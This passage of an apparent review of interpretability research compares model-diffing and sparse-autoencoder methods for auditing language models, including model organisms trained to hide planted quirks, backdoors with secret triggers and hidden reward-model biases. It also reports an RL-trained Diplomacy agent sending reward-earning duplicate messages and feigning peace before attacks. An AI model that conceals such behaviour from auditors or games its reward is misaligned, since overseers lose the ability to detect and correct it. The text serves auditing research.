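These results also weaken much of the evidence from model organisms. If a narrowly trained model represents its secret on every text, a white-box tool, including an SAE, can find the secret without being good at finding secrets in general. An SAE's success on such a model is therefore weak evidence that it would find a flaw that arose during broad training. An SAE's failure is more informative, though AuditBench's SAE tool did not compare the target with the original model. That matters because Patchscope found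 far fewer relevant words when the researchers gave it the fine-tuned model's average activation instead of the difference between that and the original model's.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also finds that how easily interpretability tools can read a model organism depends strongly on the training method. The tools it tests include SAE features, ranked by how active they are and by how much more active they are than in the original model. Minder, Slocum and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while checking that the model still learns the intended behaviour.

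### Comparing predictions

A later method does better on mixed data without looking at activations. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the two models' logits, the scores that each model gives to every possible next token. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δ_v(x) = logit_ft(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

At each position in a set of ordinary web texts, one method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears on these lists. A thousand texts with 30 positions each are usually enough. It can find a word that has become more likely but is still far too unlikely to appear in an answer.

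Kocher and colleagues repeated the mixing experiment with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Their method found more relevant tokens than the activation difference lens at every ratio, and agents given those tokens got higher grades.

Kocher and colleagues also tried it on the open copy of the Haiku model, where concealment training had made both prompting techniques from the original game fail. The most common tokens included "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate", "decimal" and the names of several chemical elements. The researchers matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 reward-model biases, but they already had the list of biases, and some matches are loose. "Math" fits a bias towards reassuring users that maths is hard, but an auditor would be unlikely to guess that bias from the word. "Chocolate" and "Kotlin" are better clues because there is little reason for either to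 become more likely across random web pages. An auditor could ask the model for a recipe or some Kotlin code and look for anything odd.

### Comparing weights

Two methods presented at ICML 2026 in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* go further and use the difference between the models to bring out the hidden behaviour. One edits the weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size:

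W_ft − W_base = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction (v) and writes to one output direction (u), with strength σ. The auditor keeps only the first piece for each matrix, adds it to the original model and questions the resulting model.

Ideally, the largest piece contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training to conceal it. The forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives an example from the AuditBench model that praises Anthropic researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the full model admitted only to hedging too much. The truncated model said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as different people.

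With 15 such prompts and ten guesses, GPT-5 identified the planted behaviour for 85 to 98% of the document-trained models but only 18 to 38% of the transcript-trained ones. These rates are not directly comparable with the SAE's rates on AuditBench, where the investigator was the smaller Haiku 4.5 and had no access to the original model. The post also offers a reason for the gap between the two groups. Truncation can at best undo the concealment training, and transcript-trained models seldom confessed even before that training, so undoing it does not help if a model never learned to describe its behaviour.

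One piece may also be too few for a model with many habits. On a model with the 52 reward-model biases, keeping one piece revealed none of them. Keeping two pieces revealed three biases. Keeping three also revealed three, and the investigator began to suspect reward models. The post describes this test as preliminary, and its account of what each piece does remains unconfirmed.

The other ICML method, adversarial decoding, leaves the weights alone and exaggerates the difference in logits while the model writes. Methods of this kind commonly choose the next token from

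logit_ft + α (logit_ft − logit_base)

where a larger α favours tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Suppose an ordinary word scores 8 in both models, while a revealing word scores 5 in the fine-tuned model and 3 in the original. With α = 2, the revealing word rises to 9 and overtakes the ordinary one. Kocher and colleagues point out the risk in such amplification, which is that the text may become incoherent before α is large enough to bring out a rare word.

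Adversarial decoding matched the weight method's results on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model, by using the fine-tuned model with a safety prompt as the reference. An auditor can therefore use it without access to an earlier version of the model, while the activation difference lens and the weight method both fail in that case.

### A crosscoder designed for small changes

Crosscoders have improved since the lens appeared. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared and add a term to the loss:

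L_Δ = ‖(x_ft − x_base) − Σ z_j (v_j − u_j)‖², summed over the non-shared features

As before, u_j and v_j are a feature's directions in the original and fine-tuned models. The term rewards the dictionary for explaining the difference between the models, so a small change no longer has to compete with everything they share. Part of the training text is the two models' answers to general prompts, which makes their differences more prominent.

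The researchers tested ten organisms of the same four kinds as in the lens study, and for each they examined the three features with the most lopsided directions. The new crosscoder produced a feature that controlled or clearly reflected the planted behaviour in all ten cases, while earlier designs did so in at most six. When both inputs came from the same model, no feature stood out, which is some evidence that the method does not find differences where none exist.

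The crosscoder and the lens performed roughly equally well overall. Their scores were similar for false facts and emergent misalignment and perfect for the secret-word game, but the lens did better on the cat lover. The comparison is loose because Kassem and colleagues did not rerun the lens. They used its best published scores, which came from agents that could question the model. They gave their own grader only five passages and two steered answers, but for a feature they had already checked against the known behaviour. The crosscoder also trained on about 200 million tokens, including the fine-tuning data by default (omitting them made little difference), while the lens averages over 50,000 token positions.

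### Several changes at once, and rare ones

The lens uses a single average direction, so if fine-tuning changes two things, the lens mixes them, and changes that push in opposite directions on different texts can cancel out. A dictionary can represent them as separate features. In the models with emergent misalignment, for example, the new crosscoder had one feature that made answers harmful and another that made the model refuse even harmless requests. An auditor who saw only their average might not have realised that training had affected refusals.

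Non-negative matrix factorization can also separate changes, without an SAE. Kocher and colleagues used it on a model with false beliefs about both baking and comments in Python code. They arranged the logit differences in a table, with a row for each position in the text and a column for each token, and used the factorization to find groups of tokens that rose together. One group was about baking, in English and Chinese, another was mostly about code, and a third consisted of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents. These groups form a small dictionary, but they don't need labels because they are already made of words.

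Rare behaviours are harder to detect from an average over texts. Suppose one change adds a vector of length 1 to the activations on every text, and another adds a vector of length 10 on one text in a thousand. The second contributes only 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the average, a hundredth of what the first contributes. The lens also uses only the first five tokens, which provide little context to trigger a conditional behaviour. A dictionary trained on the differences could give the rare change its own feature. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compares SAEs trained this way with crosscoders on backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a trigger.

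But such a dictionary still needs text that contains the trigger, and the choice of text matters for simpler methods too. On the open copy of the Haiku model, Kocher and colleagues found tokens for colours only when they used Spanish or multilingual text, because the bias concerned colour words in Spanish answers. For backdoor detection, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) tries to get more from the average by multiplying δ by an estimate of how a change at that layer affects the model's final layer, so that the resulting words reflect δ's effects later in the model.

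Auditors can examine a model's weights without knowing the trigger, since fine-tuning has changed them whether or not the trigger appears. *Weight diff SVD for LLM monitoring* reports that the main directions of the weight change correspond to the fine-tuned behaviours, and that monitoring activations along them detects the use of a backdoor almost perfectly. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a small trained add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it was changed. It was tested on Qwen and Gemma models that brought up a particular topic only after a secret phrase. With the add-on, the models could report the topic without being given the phrase.

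## Searching text collections with SAE features

Researchers can also use SAEs to study text itself, rather than using text to bring out differences between models. They pass a collection of documents through a reader model and treat its SAE features as labels for what each document contains. The documents may be news headlines, another model's answers or the logs of a training run. Researchers don't need access to the model that wrote a document, so the method works on text from closed models such as GPT-5. But it can't reveal anything that doesn't appear in the text, such as a secret that a model keeps out of its answers.

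### Which headlines get clicks

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for concepts in a text that predict an outcome. The headline study that proponents of SAEs cite first used this method. It builds on *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applied SAEs to embeddings of about 425,000 scientific abstracts.

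The method starts with texts that are each paired with an outcome, such as restaurant reviews with star ratings. An embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and a top-k SAE learns to rebuild those numbers from a few features. The SAE gives each feature one value per text instead of one per token. It is also small, with 32 to 4,096 features depending on the collection, because it has to describe only one kind of text.

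A regression then selects the features that predict the outcome, by minimising

(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

Here N is the number of texts, y lists their outcomes, Z is a table with a row for each text and a column for each feature, and β holds the features' coefficients. For yes-or-no outcomes, a logistic loss replaces the first term. A larger λ pushes more coefficients to exactly zero, and the researchers adjust it until 20 features remain.

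GPT-4o names each of the 20 features by comparing ten texts on which it is strongly active with ten on which it is weakly active. It proposes three names, and the researchers keep the one that best matches the feature's activity on a sample of 200 texts. GPT-4o-mini then reads texts held out from the earlier steps and marks which ones fit each name. A second regression tests whether these marks predict the outcome. This test doesn't use the feature's own values, so a feature that predicts the outcome can still fail if its name is wrong.

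Movva and colleagues used three real collections. The first had about 14,000 pairs of headlines from Upworthy, a website that had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. The second had 220,000 Yelp restaurant reviews. The third had 142,000 excerpts from speeches in the US Congress of 2005 to 2007, with the speaker's party as the outcome.

They compared the method with three other methods. BERTopic sorts texts into topics by their embeddings, and a language model names the topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to name its neurons. HypoGeniC prompts a language model for hypotheses using labelled examples, then prompts it again with the examples that those hypotheses get wrong. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per collection, and the table gives the number that were significant on held-out text.

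| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Cost for speeches | Time for speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | $1.29 | 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | $69.92 | 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | $0.19 | 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | $11.02 | 10 hours |

HypotheSAEs had 45 significant hypotheses out of 60, and the best competing method had 24. Headlines that mentioned surprise or embarrassment got more clicks, while those that included a question for the reader or described something good for a community got fewer. Some of the findings about speeches added to earlier research by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy, who had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. When Movva and colleagues asked for 100 hypotheses about the speeches, 33 were significant, and 28 of these still helped to predict the party after they controlled for the 300 phrases.

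The count of 45 overstates the lead. Six of the 15 significant hypotheses about reviews concern bad service or badly behaved staff. On the same reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses together explained slightly more of the variation in ratings than the SAE's did (78% against 76%), although its best ones, such as disappointment with the whole meal, nearly restated the rating. HypoGeniC also had to use GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, whereas the stronger GPT-4o named the SAE's features.

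A hypothesis can also be statistically significant but uninteresting. For example, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted a Republican speaker, probably because Republicans held the majority and managed the chamber's routine business.

Because the features exist before anyone looks at the outcome, researchers can change how they select features without retraining the SAE. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects features based partly on properties that the researcher names, such as the period a speech comes from. This can reveal a difference that reverses from one period to the next and so cancels out overall. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses an SAE trained on a separate corpus and tests the features without first filtering them by outcome, so researchers know how many tests they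 are running and can correct for multiple testing.

### What a bad name costs

Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much a finding can suffer when words replace a feature. Let Z be 1 when the feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let Ẑ be 1 when the text fits the feature's name, and let the outcome Y lie between 0 and 1. The feature's predictive strength is

S(Z) = |E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]|

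which is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without it. S(Ẑ) is the same quantity for the name. Then

|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of texts fitting the name that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the name. Most features are active on few texts, so the denominator is close to 1. If a feature changes the chance of winning a headline test by 0.30, and its name has a precision and recall of 0.9, then fitting the name must change that chance by at least about 0.20.

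With realistic numbers, there is often no guarantee. The strongest hypothesis about headlines had an S(Ẑ) of 0.26. On the reviews, the best of ten candidate names for a typical feature had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.79. If precision and recall were both 0.79, the worst-case loss from naming would be at least 0.21. The actual loss can be much smaller, so the researchers measured it directly. For each of the 20 most predictive features for the reviews, they compared the best and worst of ten names. The best names together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, and the worst explained 61%.

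One feature had two names, "mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" and a vaguer one about the restaurant attempting to respond to a complaint. The first name explained 10% of the variation by itself, and the second explained 0.3%, which was not significant. An investigator who had only the second name would have discarded a real finding. Testing on held-out text protects against false discoveries, but it doesn't prevent investigators from missing a real one when the feature is poorly described.

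### One reader for any text

HypotheSAEs needs an SAE for each collection and an outcome to predict. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a single existing SAE, the same Goodfire SAE for Llama 3.3 70B as in AuditBench. For each text, it records the highest value that each feature reaches on any token. This turns every text into a list of 65,536 numbers, one per feature, and most of the features have labels.

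To compare collections, they calculated the share of texts in which each feature was active and looked for the largest differences. They then wrote new names for the top 200 features, had a language model turn these into at most ten hypotheses, and had a judge model check every answer for the hypothesised property. (How this compares with simply asking a language model to read the answers is a separate question, and the results depend on the task.)

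In a comparison of ten leading models on 1,000 chat prompts, Grok-4 stood out for asking what the user meant and offering more help. One riddle began with eggs in a carton and ended by asking how many had left the basket, and Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket before. LLaVA-Next, a model for images and text fine-tuned from the chatbot Vicuna, sometimes put a stray "nobody" or "everybody" into its answers. Few people would have thought to test for such an odd fault.

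The same approach can track how a company's models change over time. Jiang and colleagues compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, and found that each generation discussed trade-offs more often. Personalised offers to follow up on some detail began with GPT-4.1. The features also suggested that newer models increasingly treated objects as people during role-play. The researchers confirmed this on 185 new role-play prompts, where GPT-5 treated objects as people almost every time.

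Two of their four tasks begin with a property the user has named. In one, they searched for texts with a given property by finding features with names similar to it and ranking texts by those features' values. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about such loops, while the SAE returned a text that repeated the same French words. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE matched or beat the other search methods, and combining it with the strongest of them worked better still. The SAE worked best on chat answers and similar text, which resemble the data Goodfire used to train it. These results are a partial exception to Peng and colleagues' advice against using SAEs to act on known concepts.

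In the other, they grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems using only features whose names related to step-by-step reasoning. This grouped the solutions by how they were written, such as with "first" and "then" or with "so" and "since". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same solutions by subject, such as money or time, even when the researchers used an embedding model that accepts instructions and asked it to focus on reasoning style. But the SAE's groups were less distinct. A language model given only the group descriptions put between 55% and 75% of the solutions back in the right group, compared with over 90% for two of the three groups from ordinary embeddings.

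### A phrase learned from training data

The remaining task, finding properties that occur together unexpectedly, led to the toolkit's best discovery. Jiang and colleagues scored each pair of features by normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln( p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) ) / (−ln p(i, j))

where p(i) is the share of texts with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both. The score is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose that in 1,000 texts each of two features occurs in 20, and that they occur together in 10. Chance would produce an overlap of 0.4 texts, and the score is ln 25 / ln 100 ≈ 0.70. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only high-scoring pairs whose names had little in common.

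The first test used 990 ordinary texts mixed with ten artificial ones, including Croatian text full of emojis and explanations of baseball rules in slang. The SAE recovered the planted correlations. A language model given the whole collection and allowed to suggest any correlations found them only for some orderings of the texts.

The researchers then examined 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tulu-3, an open model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the answers, because many solutions to maths problems ended with the sentence "I hope it is correct". Again, the language model had not detected the connection. The researchers wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to use the sentence, whereas Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B never used it. Tulu-3 also used it for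 some programming problems, mainly those that had several parts and a named character, as many of the maths problems did.

The researchers predicted a model's behaviour from its training data and then observed it, which is strong evidence of a real discovery. But Tulu-3's developers had already published the formatting instruction that produced the sentence, though it is unclear whether they wanted the model to learn it. Counting repeated phrases in the answers would also have found the sentence, but not its connection with characters and multi-part questions.

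Searching for pairs of features produces false leads, because 65,536 features form about 2.1 billion pairs and some will score high by chance. Jiang and colleagues had a judge model recheck a sample of the pairs, and those from the SAE held up better than those from a language model or a topic model. People still had to look through the list and decide which pairs mattered.

### Training logs from the game Diplomacy

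Training logs are harder to read than chat answers because they are so long. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Qwen3-235B as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and betray one another. The model played France and earned a reward of 1 for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during certain phases. Its play improved in one training run but not in another.

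Each game was about 50,000 tokens long. The researchers ran 1,800 games (114 GB) through Gemma 3 27B with an SAE of about 262,000 features, in overlapping passages of 1,024 tokens. They then looked for features whose activity in the model's own output rose or fell over the successful run. Many features meant little in isolation, so a language model rated how interesting each one was, dropped the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest into "meta-features". For example, features for Napoleon, empire and royal titles together suggested the hypothesis that the model increasingly spoke like an emperor.

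For comparison, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise each game, then summarise the summaries for each batch of training. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the play had changed.

The SAE found habits visible in a few words, such as the imperial role-play, ultimatums, sudden changes of language, garbled text and the model correcting itself mid-thought. The summaries revealed patterns across a whole game, such as growing hostility to Germany, offers of peace before an attack, and fewer mistakes with the game's tools.

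One SAE feature showed the model sending duplicate messages, which is unsurprising because each message earned a reward. While following up on this feature, the researchers found through their own reading that the model had also begun writing duplicate diary entries, which was surprising because those earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both patterns.

Another feature differed between the two training runs starting at batch 6, three batches before their rewards diverged. It was active when the model correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game, which the model in the failing run never learned to do. This is a useful early warning, but the model had only ten tools, and counting calls to each one would probably have revealed the same problem just as early.

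### Which findings helped people

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where they came from. They judged 90% of the summariser's hypotheses helpful, compared with 85% of the meta-features and 63% of the single features.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses were useful in practice. They showed language models two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which, with and without a hypothesis as a hint. The hint significantly improved the answers for 26 of 29 meta-features (90%), 9 of 20 single features (45%) and 3 of the summariser's 14 hypotheses (21%).

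These figures are weaker evidence of changes during training than they appear. If the hypothesis was that a behaviour had increased, the late passage was taken from where the behaviour occurred, while the early one was random. A judge who could recognise the behaviour would therefore answer correctly even if it had not become more common. When both passages were random, the average gain was 7 percentage points for SAE features and 8.3 for the summariser's hypotheses. The passages were also only 250 tokens long, too short to show most patterns that develop over a game.

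The hints helped people less. In a second study, 32 volunteers did the same task with 18 of the hypotheses. Without a hint, they were right about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. The table shows how much each hint raised or lowered their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Effect on accuracy | From the SAE | From the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Claiming spheres of influence (+52), imperial role-play (+35), ultimatums (+32), alliances against a common enemy (+27), analysing rivals' motives (+23), asserting military strength (+15), reflecting on its own manipulation (+12) | Focus on Germany (+41) |
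| Little change or worse | Offering exchanges (−2), formal non-aggression pacts (−15), garbled text (−19), tool errors (−23), foreign languages (−28) | Aggression (−15), deception (−23), risk-taking (−26), fewer early defeats (−28), less trouble with tools (−48) |

The useful hints mostly described a tone or a turn of phrase that a reader could spot in a short passage. The hint about foreign languages did harm partly because several of the pairs contained no foreign language, so people had nothing to look for. The same hint had helped the language models by 34 points. The figures for individual hypotheses are very rough, since 277 responses over 18 hypotheses is about 15 each, and volunteers gave roughly half of those before seeing the hint. But the contrast with the developers' ratings shows that people who know a system well can find a hypothesis interesting and clear even when it does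 not help anyone tell two passages apart.

As a final test, the researchers added ten strategies, each with three quoted examples, to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model playing France. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006 from ten games with the added text and ten without. That p-value is consistent with 20 games in each group, but with ten, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05.

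Even if the gain is real, it is hard to attribute to the SAE. Yan and colleagues describe all ten strategies as meta-features, but two of them, opposing Germany and taking risks, match hypotheses from the summariser. The quoted examples alone, or any advice of similar length, might have helped too, but the researchers tested neither possibility.

### What a fixed list offers

SAEs save the most time and money on large collections. A language model that checks 20 hypotheses against 200,000 reviews must make four million judgements, and a method that keeps revising its hypotheses must repeat much of this work. An SAE scores a text on every feature in one pass. Movva and colleagues estimate that each of the two rival methods that score hypotheses with a language model would have cost over $500 and taken 78 hours on all 200,000 training reviews, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for their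 own method.

Researchers can also reuse the stored scores for many comparisons. When Jiang and colleagues looked for what was distinctive about three of ten models, the SAE approach processed 3.5 million tokens. Two approaches based on a language model processed 25.3 and 27.5 million, because they had to reread the answers for each comparison. For simpler comparisons, the SAE approach processed roughly half as many tokens as the alternatives. Token counts are an imperfect measure of computation, though, since most of the SAE approach's tokens went through a model with 70 billion parameters. The reduction also applies only to the search, because a language model still has to read texts to confirm a hypothesis.

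Scoring every text lets an auditor count how often a feature occurs, and so find something that appears in ten texts out of a thousand or date a change. The Napoleon features in the Diplomacy run rose sharply at batch 13, which a summary of summaries could easily have missed. Keyword counts showed the same trend, but someone first had to know to count "Napoleon".

A search that covers every text in a collection can still miss some of what the texts contain. Goodfire's SAE had names for only 61,521 of its 65,536 features, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because the company had removed many of the harmful ones, which an auditor might particularly want. Their reader could also process at most 2,048 tokens at a time. The limit for the Diplomacy reader was 1,024, so a promise and its betrayal many pages later would never appear in the same input.

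Feature names are another weakness, because a general-purpose SAE's names come from text unlike the collection under study. When Jiang and colleagues compared descriptions of musicals with those of other films, one of the top features was named "Constructing or developing a creative scenario". A poor name does little harm in ranking, because the ranking depends only on how often the feature is active, and researchers can rename the top features using passages from their own collection. It does more harm when features are selected by name. A search for texts with a given property misses a misnamed feature, and the Diplomacy pipeline also missed such a feature if the language model's description made it sound dull.

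## SAE features against a language model that reads the answers

Having a language model read two models' answers and describe the differences is simpler than comparing the answers with an SAE. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this approach against the SAE method of Jiang and colleagues in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. The two methods were about equally accurate. The language model mostly described behaviour, while the SAE method often pointed to particular words or punctuation.

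### Two methods on the same answers

The researchers took 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and got one answer to each prompt from each of two models. They did not choose the prompts to bring out any particular behaviour. The language-model method then has four steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with its two answers and lists the differences, noting which model shows each property more strongly.
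2. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, turn the descriptions into embeddings and cluster them. Because of the placeholder, "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" fall into the same cluster.
3. Gemini summarises each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The researchers restore the names and count how many descriptions in the cluster point to each model. The majority decides the direction of the hypothesis, and they discard clusters where the majority is below 65%.

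The last step is needed because any two answers differ somehow, even if they come from the same model. If wordiness varies only by chance, about half of the descriptions should point each way. But the 65% rule is a weak filter for small clusters. With 20 descriptions, chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

For the SAE method, the researchers kept the Llama reader model but gave it the prompt along with the answer, because "Yes, you should do it" means something different after a question about helping a friend than after one about hurting a friend. They also asked for 40 hypotheses instead of ten, and had Gemini reword them to match the style of the other method's hypotheses.

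### Scoring a hypothesis

Gemini 2.5 Flash was also the judge. It received a hypothesis, a prompt and the two answers in random order, and chose the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. It was not told which model the hypothesis was supposed to describe.

The researchers first ran the judge on the original 1,000 prompts and dropped the hypotheses it contradicted. The share that survived is the acceptance rate. They then tested the survivors on 500 new prompts. Let J be 1 if the judge picks the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. With n prompts,

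frequency = (number of prompts where J ≠ 0) / n

accuracy = (number of prompts where J = 1) / (number of prompts where J ≠ 0)

A judge that guessed would have an accuracy of about 50%.

One hypothesis about a misaligned model was that it "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The hypothesis had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts, and an accuracy of 100%, so the judge picked the misaligned model all 17 times. The true accuracy could be lower, because a hypothesis with a true accuracy of 84% would also get 17 out of 17 about 5% of the time.

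Jiang and colleagues had used a single score that combines the two measures. In Kempf and colleagues' notation, a similar score is

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

which is only 0.034 for the harmful advice. The combined score can also hide important distinctions. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, and so does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. An auditor looking for rare, dangerous behaviour would much rather have the first.

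Three other language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 for interestingness (how valuable it would be if true) and for abstraction. An abstraction score of 1 means the hypothesis is about particular tokens, and 5 means it is about a broad tendency, such as how a model handles uncertainty. A higher abstraction score is not always better, since a hypothesis like "produces better responses" is very abstract but of little use.

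### Two fine-tuned models

The misaligned model was a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with emergent misalignment from training on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice, which was the most important finding. The SAE method described advice that was potentially harmful or went against good practice, often presented as a simplified or overconfident solution. That hypothesis applied to 17.2% of the prompts, with an accuracy of 96.5%. It covered about five times as many prompts as the language model's hypothesis with little loss of accuracy, though some of the extra cases may have been just simplistic advice.

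Only the language model detected that the misaligned model's answers were shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model. It also detected made-up facts in the misaligned model's answers.

The SAE method may have missed the length because it counts a feature as present in an answer if even one token activates it. Take a hypothetical feature that is active on 0.2% of tokens in both models, independently of the tokens around it. The chance that it appears somewhere in an answer is

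1 − 0.998⁶⁸ ≈ 13% for 68 tokens

1 − 0.998⁴⁹⁶ ≈ 63% for 496 tokens

The feature would seem far more common in the original model, even though it fires equally often per token in both. A large difference in length can therefore shift thousands of features that aren't about length, and some may rank high only because of that difference.

The second model was a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. Both reported shorter answers and occasional repetitive or broken text, which were real side effects of the fine-tuning. This time the SAE method did pick up the shorter length, through a feature related to the end of a message.

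### Two versions of Gemini

The third comparison, between a stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a newer preview, had no planted behaviour. Both methods found undocumented differences between the two versions. The preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version was more conversational. The researchers checked the formatting by counting how many answers contained a table, which rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and how many contained equations in LaTeX, a notation for mathematics, which rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The SAE method reported the increase in mathematical notation directly, whereas the language model only implied it by describing the stable version as lacking advanced formatting.

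These are discoveries in the sense that nobody had told either method to look for tables, and the counts confirm them without relying on a feature or a judge. But they are minor, and the raters gave both hypotheses about tables the lowest possible score for interestingness.

Both methods were less accurate here than on the fine-tuned models. The language model averaged 63.4% and the SAE method 72.3%, compared with over 87% for both on Qwen and Gemma. Differences between two releases of a commercial model are probably subtler than the effects of narrow fine-tuning, so results from model organisms may overstate how well both methods work in ordinary use.

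### Tokens and behaviour

The table compares hypotheses from the two methods about roughly the same difference.

| Difference | Method | Accuracy | Frequency | Abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: harmful advice | Language model | 100% | 3.4% | 5.0 |
| | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% | 5.0 |
| Gemma: shorter answers | Language model | 97.3% | 83.0% | 4.0 |
| | SAE | 96.3% | 32.7% | 3.67 |
| Gemini: more tables | Language model | 96.5% | 11.4% | 3.0 |
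| | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% | 1.33 |
| Gemini: more headings and sections | Language model | 70.0% | 87.4% | 3.0 |
| | SAE | 78.7% | 72.4% | 2.67 |

The methods differ most clearly in abstraction. The language model's average abstraction scores were between 3.8 and 4.3 in the three experiments, and the SAE method's were between 2.4 and 3.5. For the tables in Gemini, the language model wrote that the preview presented information in an organised way, while the SAE method mentioned the vertical bars and hyphens that make up a table. The SAE method also reported that the misaligned Qwen used more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encouraged harmful actions. An auditor would have to work out that the important finding was the encouragement of harmful actions.

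This is what one would expect, since an SAE works token by token, while the language model reads two whole answers side by side.

Kempf and colleagues got similarly low-level results from a method without an SAE. At each token of an answer, they calculated

score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

where KL is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, and H₁ and H₂ measure how uncertain each model is. The score is high where both models are confident but expect different things. The researchers let both Gemini versions continue from these points and asked a language model to describe how the continuations differed. Most of the differences were in formatting, such as single or double dollar signs around an equation.

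Kempf and colleagues suggest using SAEs for low-level details and language models for broader behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, summarises their results similarly. However, a language model can also find low-level details if it is free to experiment. The agents in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, which write their own prompts, found that Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ended every answer with a line break, even when told not to. They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused to explain how to make weapons. A fixed set of prompts would reveal the helpline habit only if it included such requests.

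The case for the SAE method is stronger when there are many models to compare. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with two language-model methods, one of which also clustered descriptions of differences. When they looked for what set one model apart from many others, the SAE's hypotheses passed the judge's check more often and covered more of that model's distinctive answers. With only two models, the SAE's coverage was similar or slightly worse. Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs, so the two studies largely agree. Kempf and colleagues also scored only the quality of the hypotheses, not their cost, which Jiang and colleagues had reported was lower for SAEs.

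The language model method usually had the higher acceptance rate, perhaps partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote the descriptions of differences and judged the hypotheses based on them. The SAE method also relied on Gemini, but only to name features and combine them into hypotheses. Repeating the comparison with a judge from another company would show how much this matters. The scores also cover only the hypotheses that each method produced. Nobody has a complete list of the true differences between the two versions of Gemini, so we can't tell how many both methods missed.

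### Why neither method found the assumed gender

Kempf and colleagues investigated their failure on Gemma. The fine-tuned model assumed a female user when asked what to wear to a wedding, so the training had worked. But WildChat has few questions of that kind, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal an assumption about gender. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of the 57 from both the fine-tuned and the original model. Both assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger test with 513 promising prompts had the same result.

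Both methods therefore read answers that contained almost no sign of the planted behaviour. The judge might not have recognised it anyway. When two answers about packing for Morocco both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women", the judge decided that only one assumed a female user.

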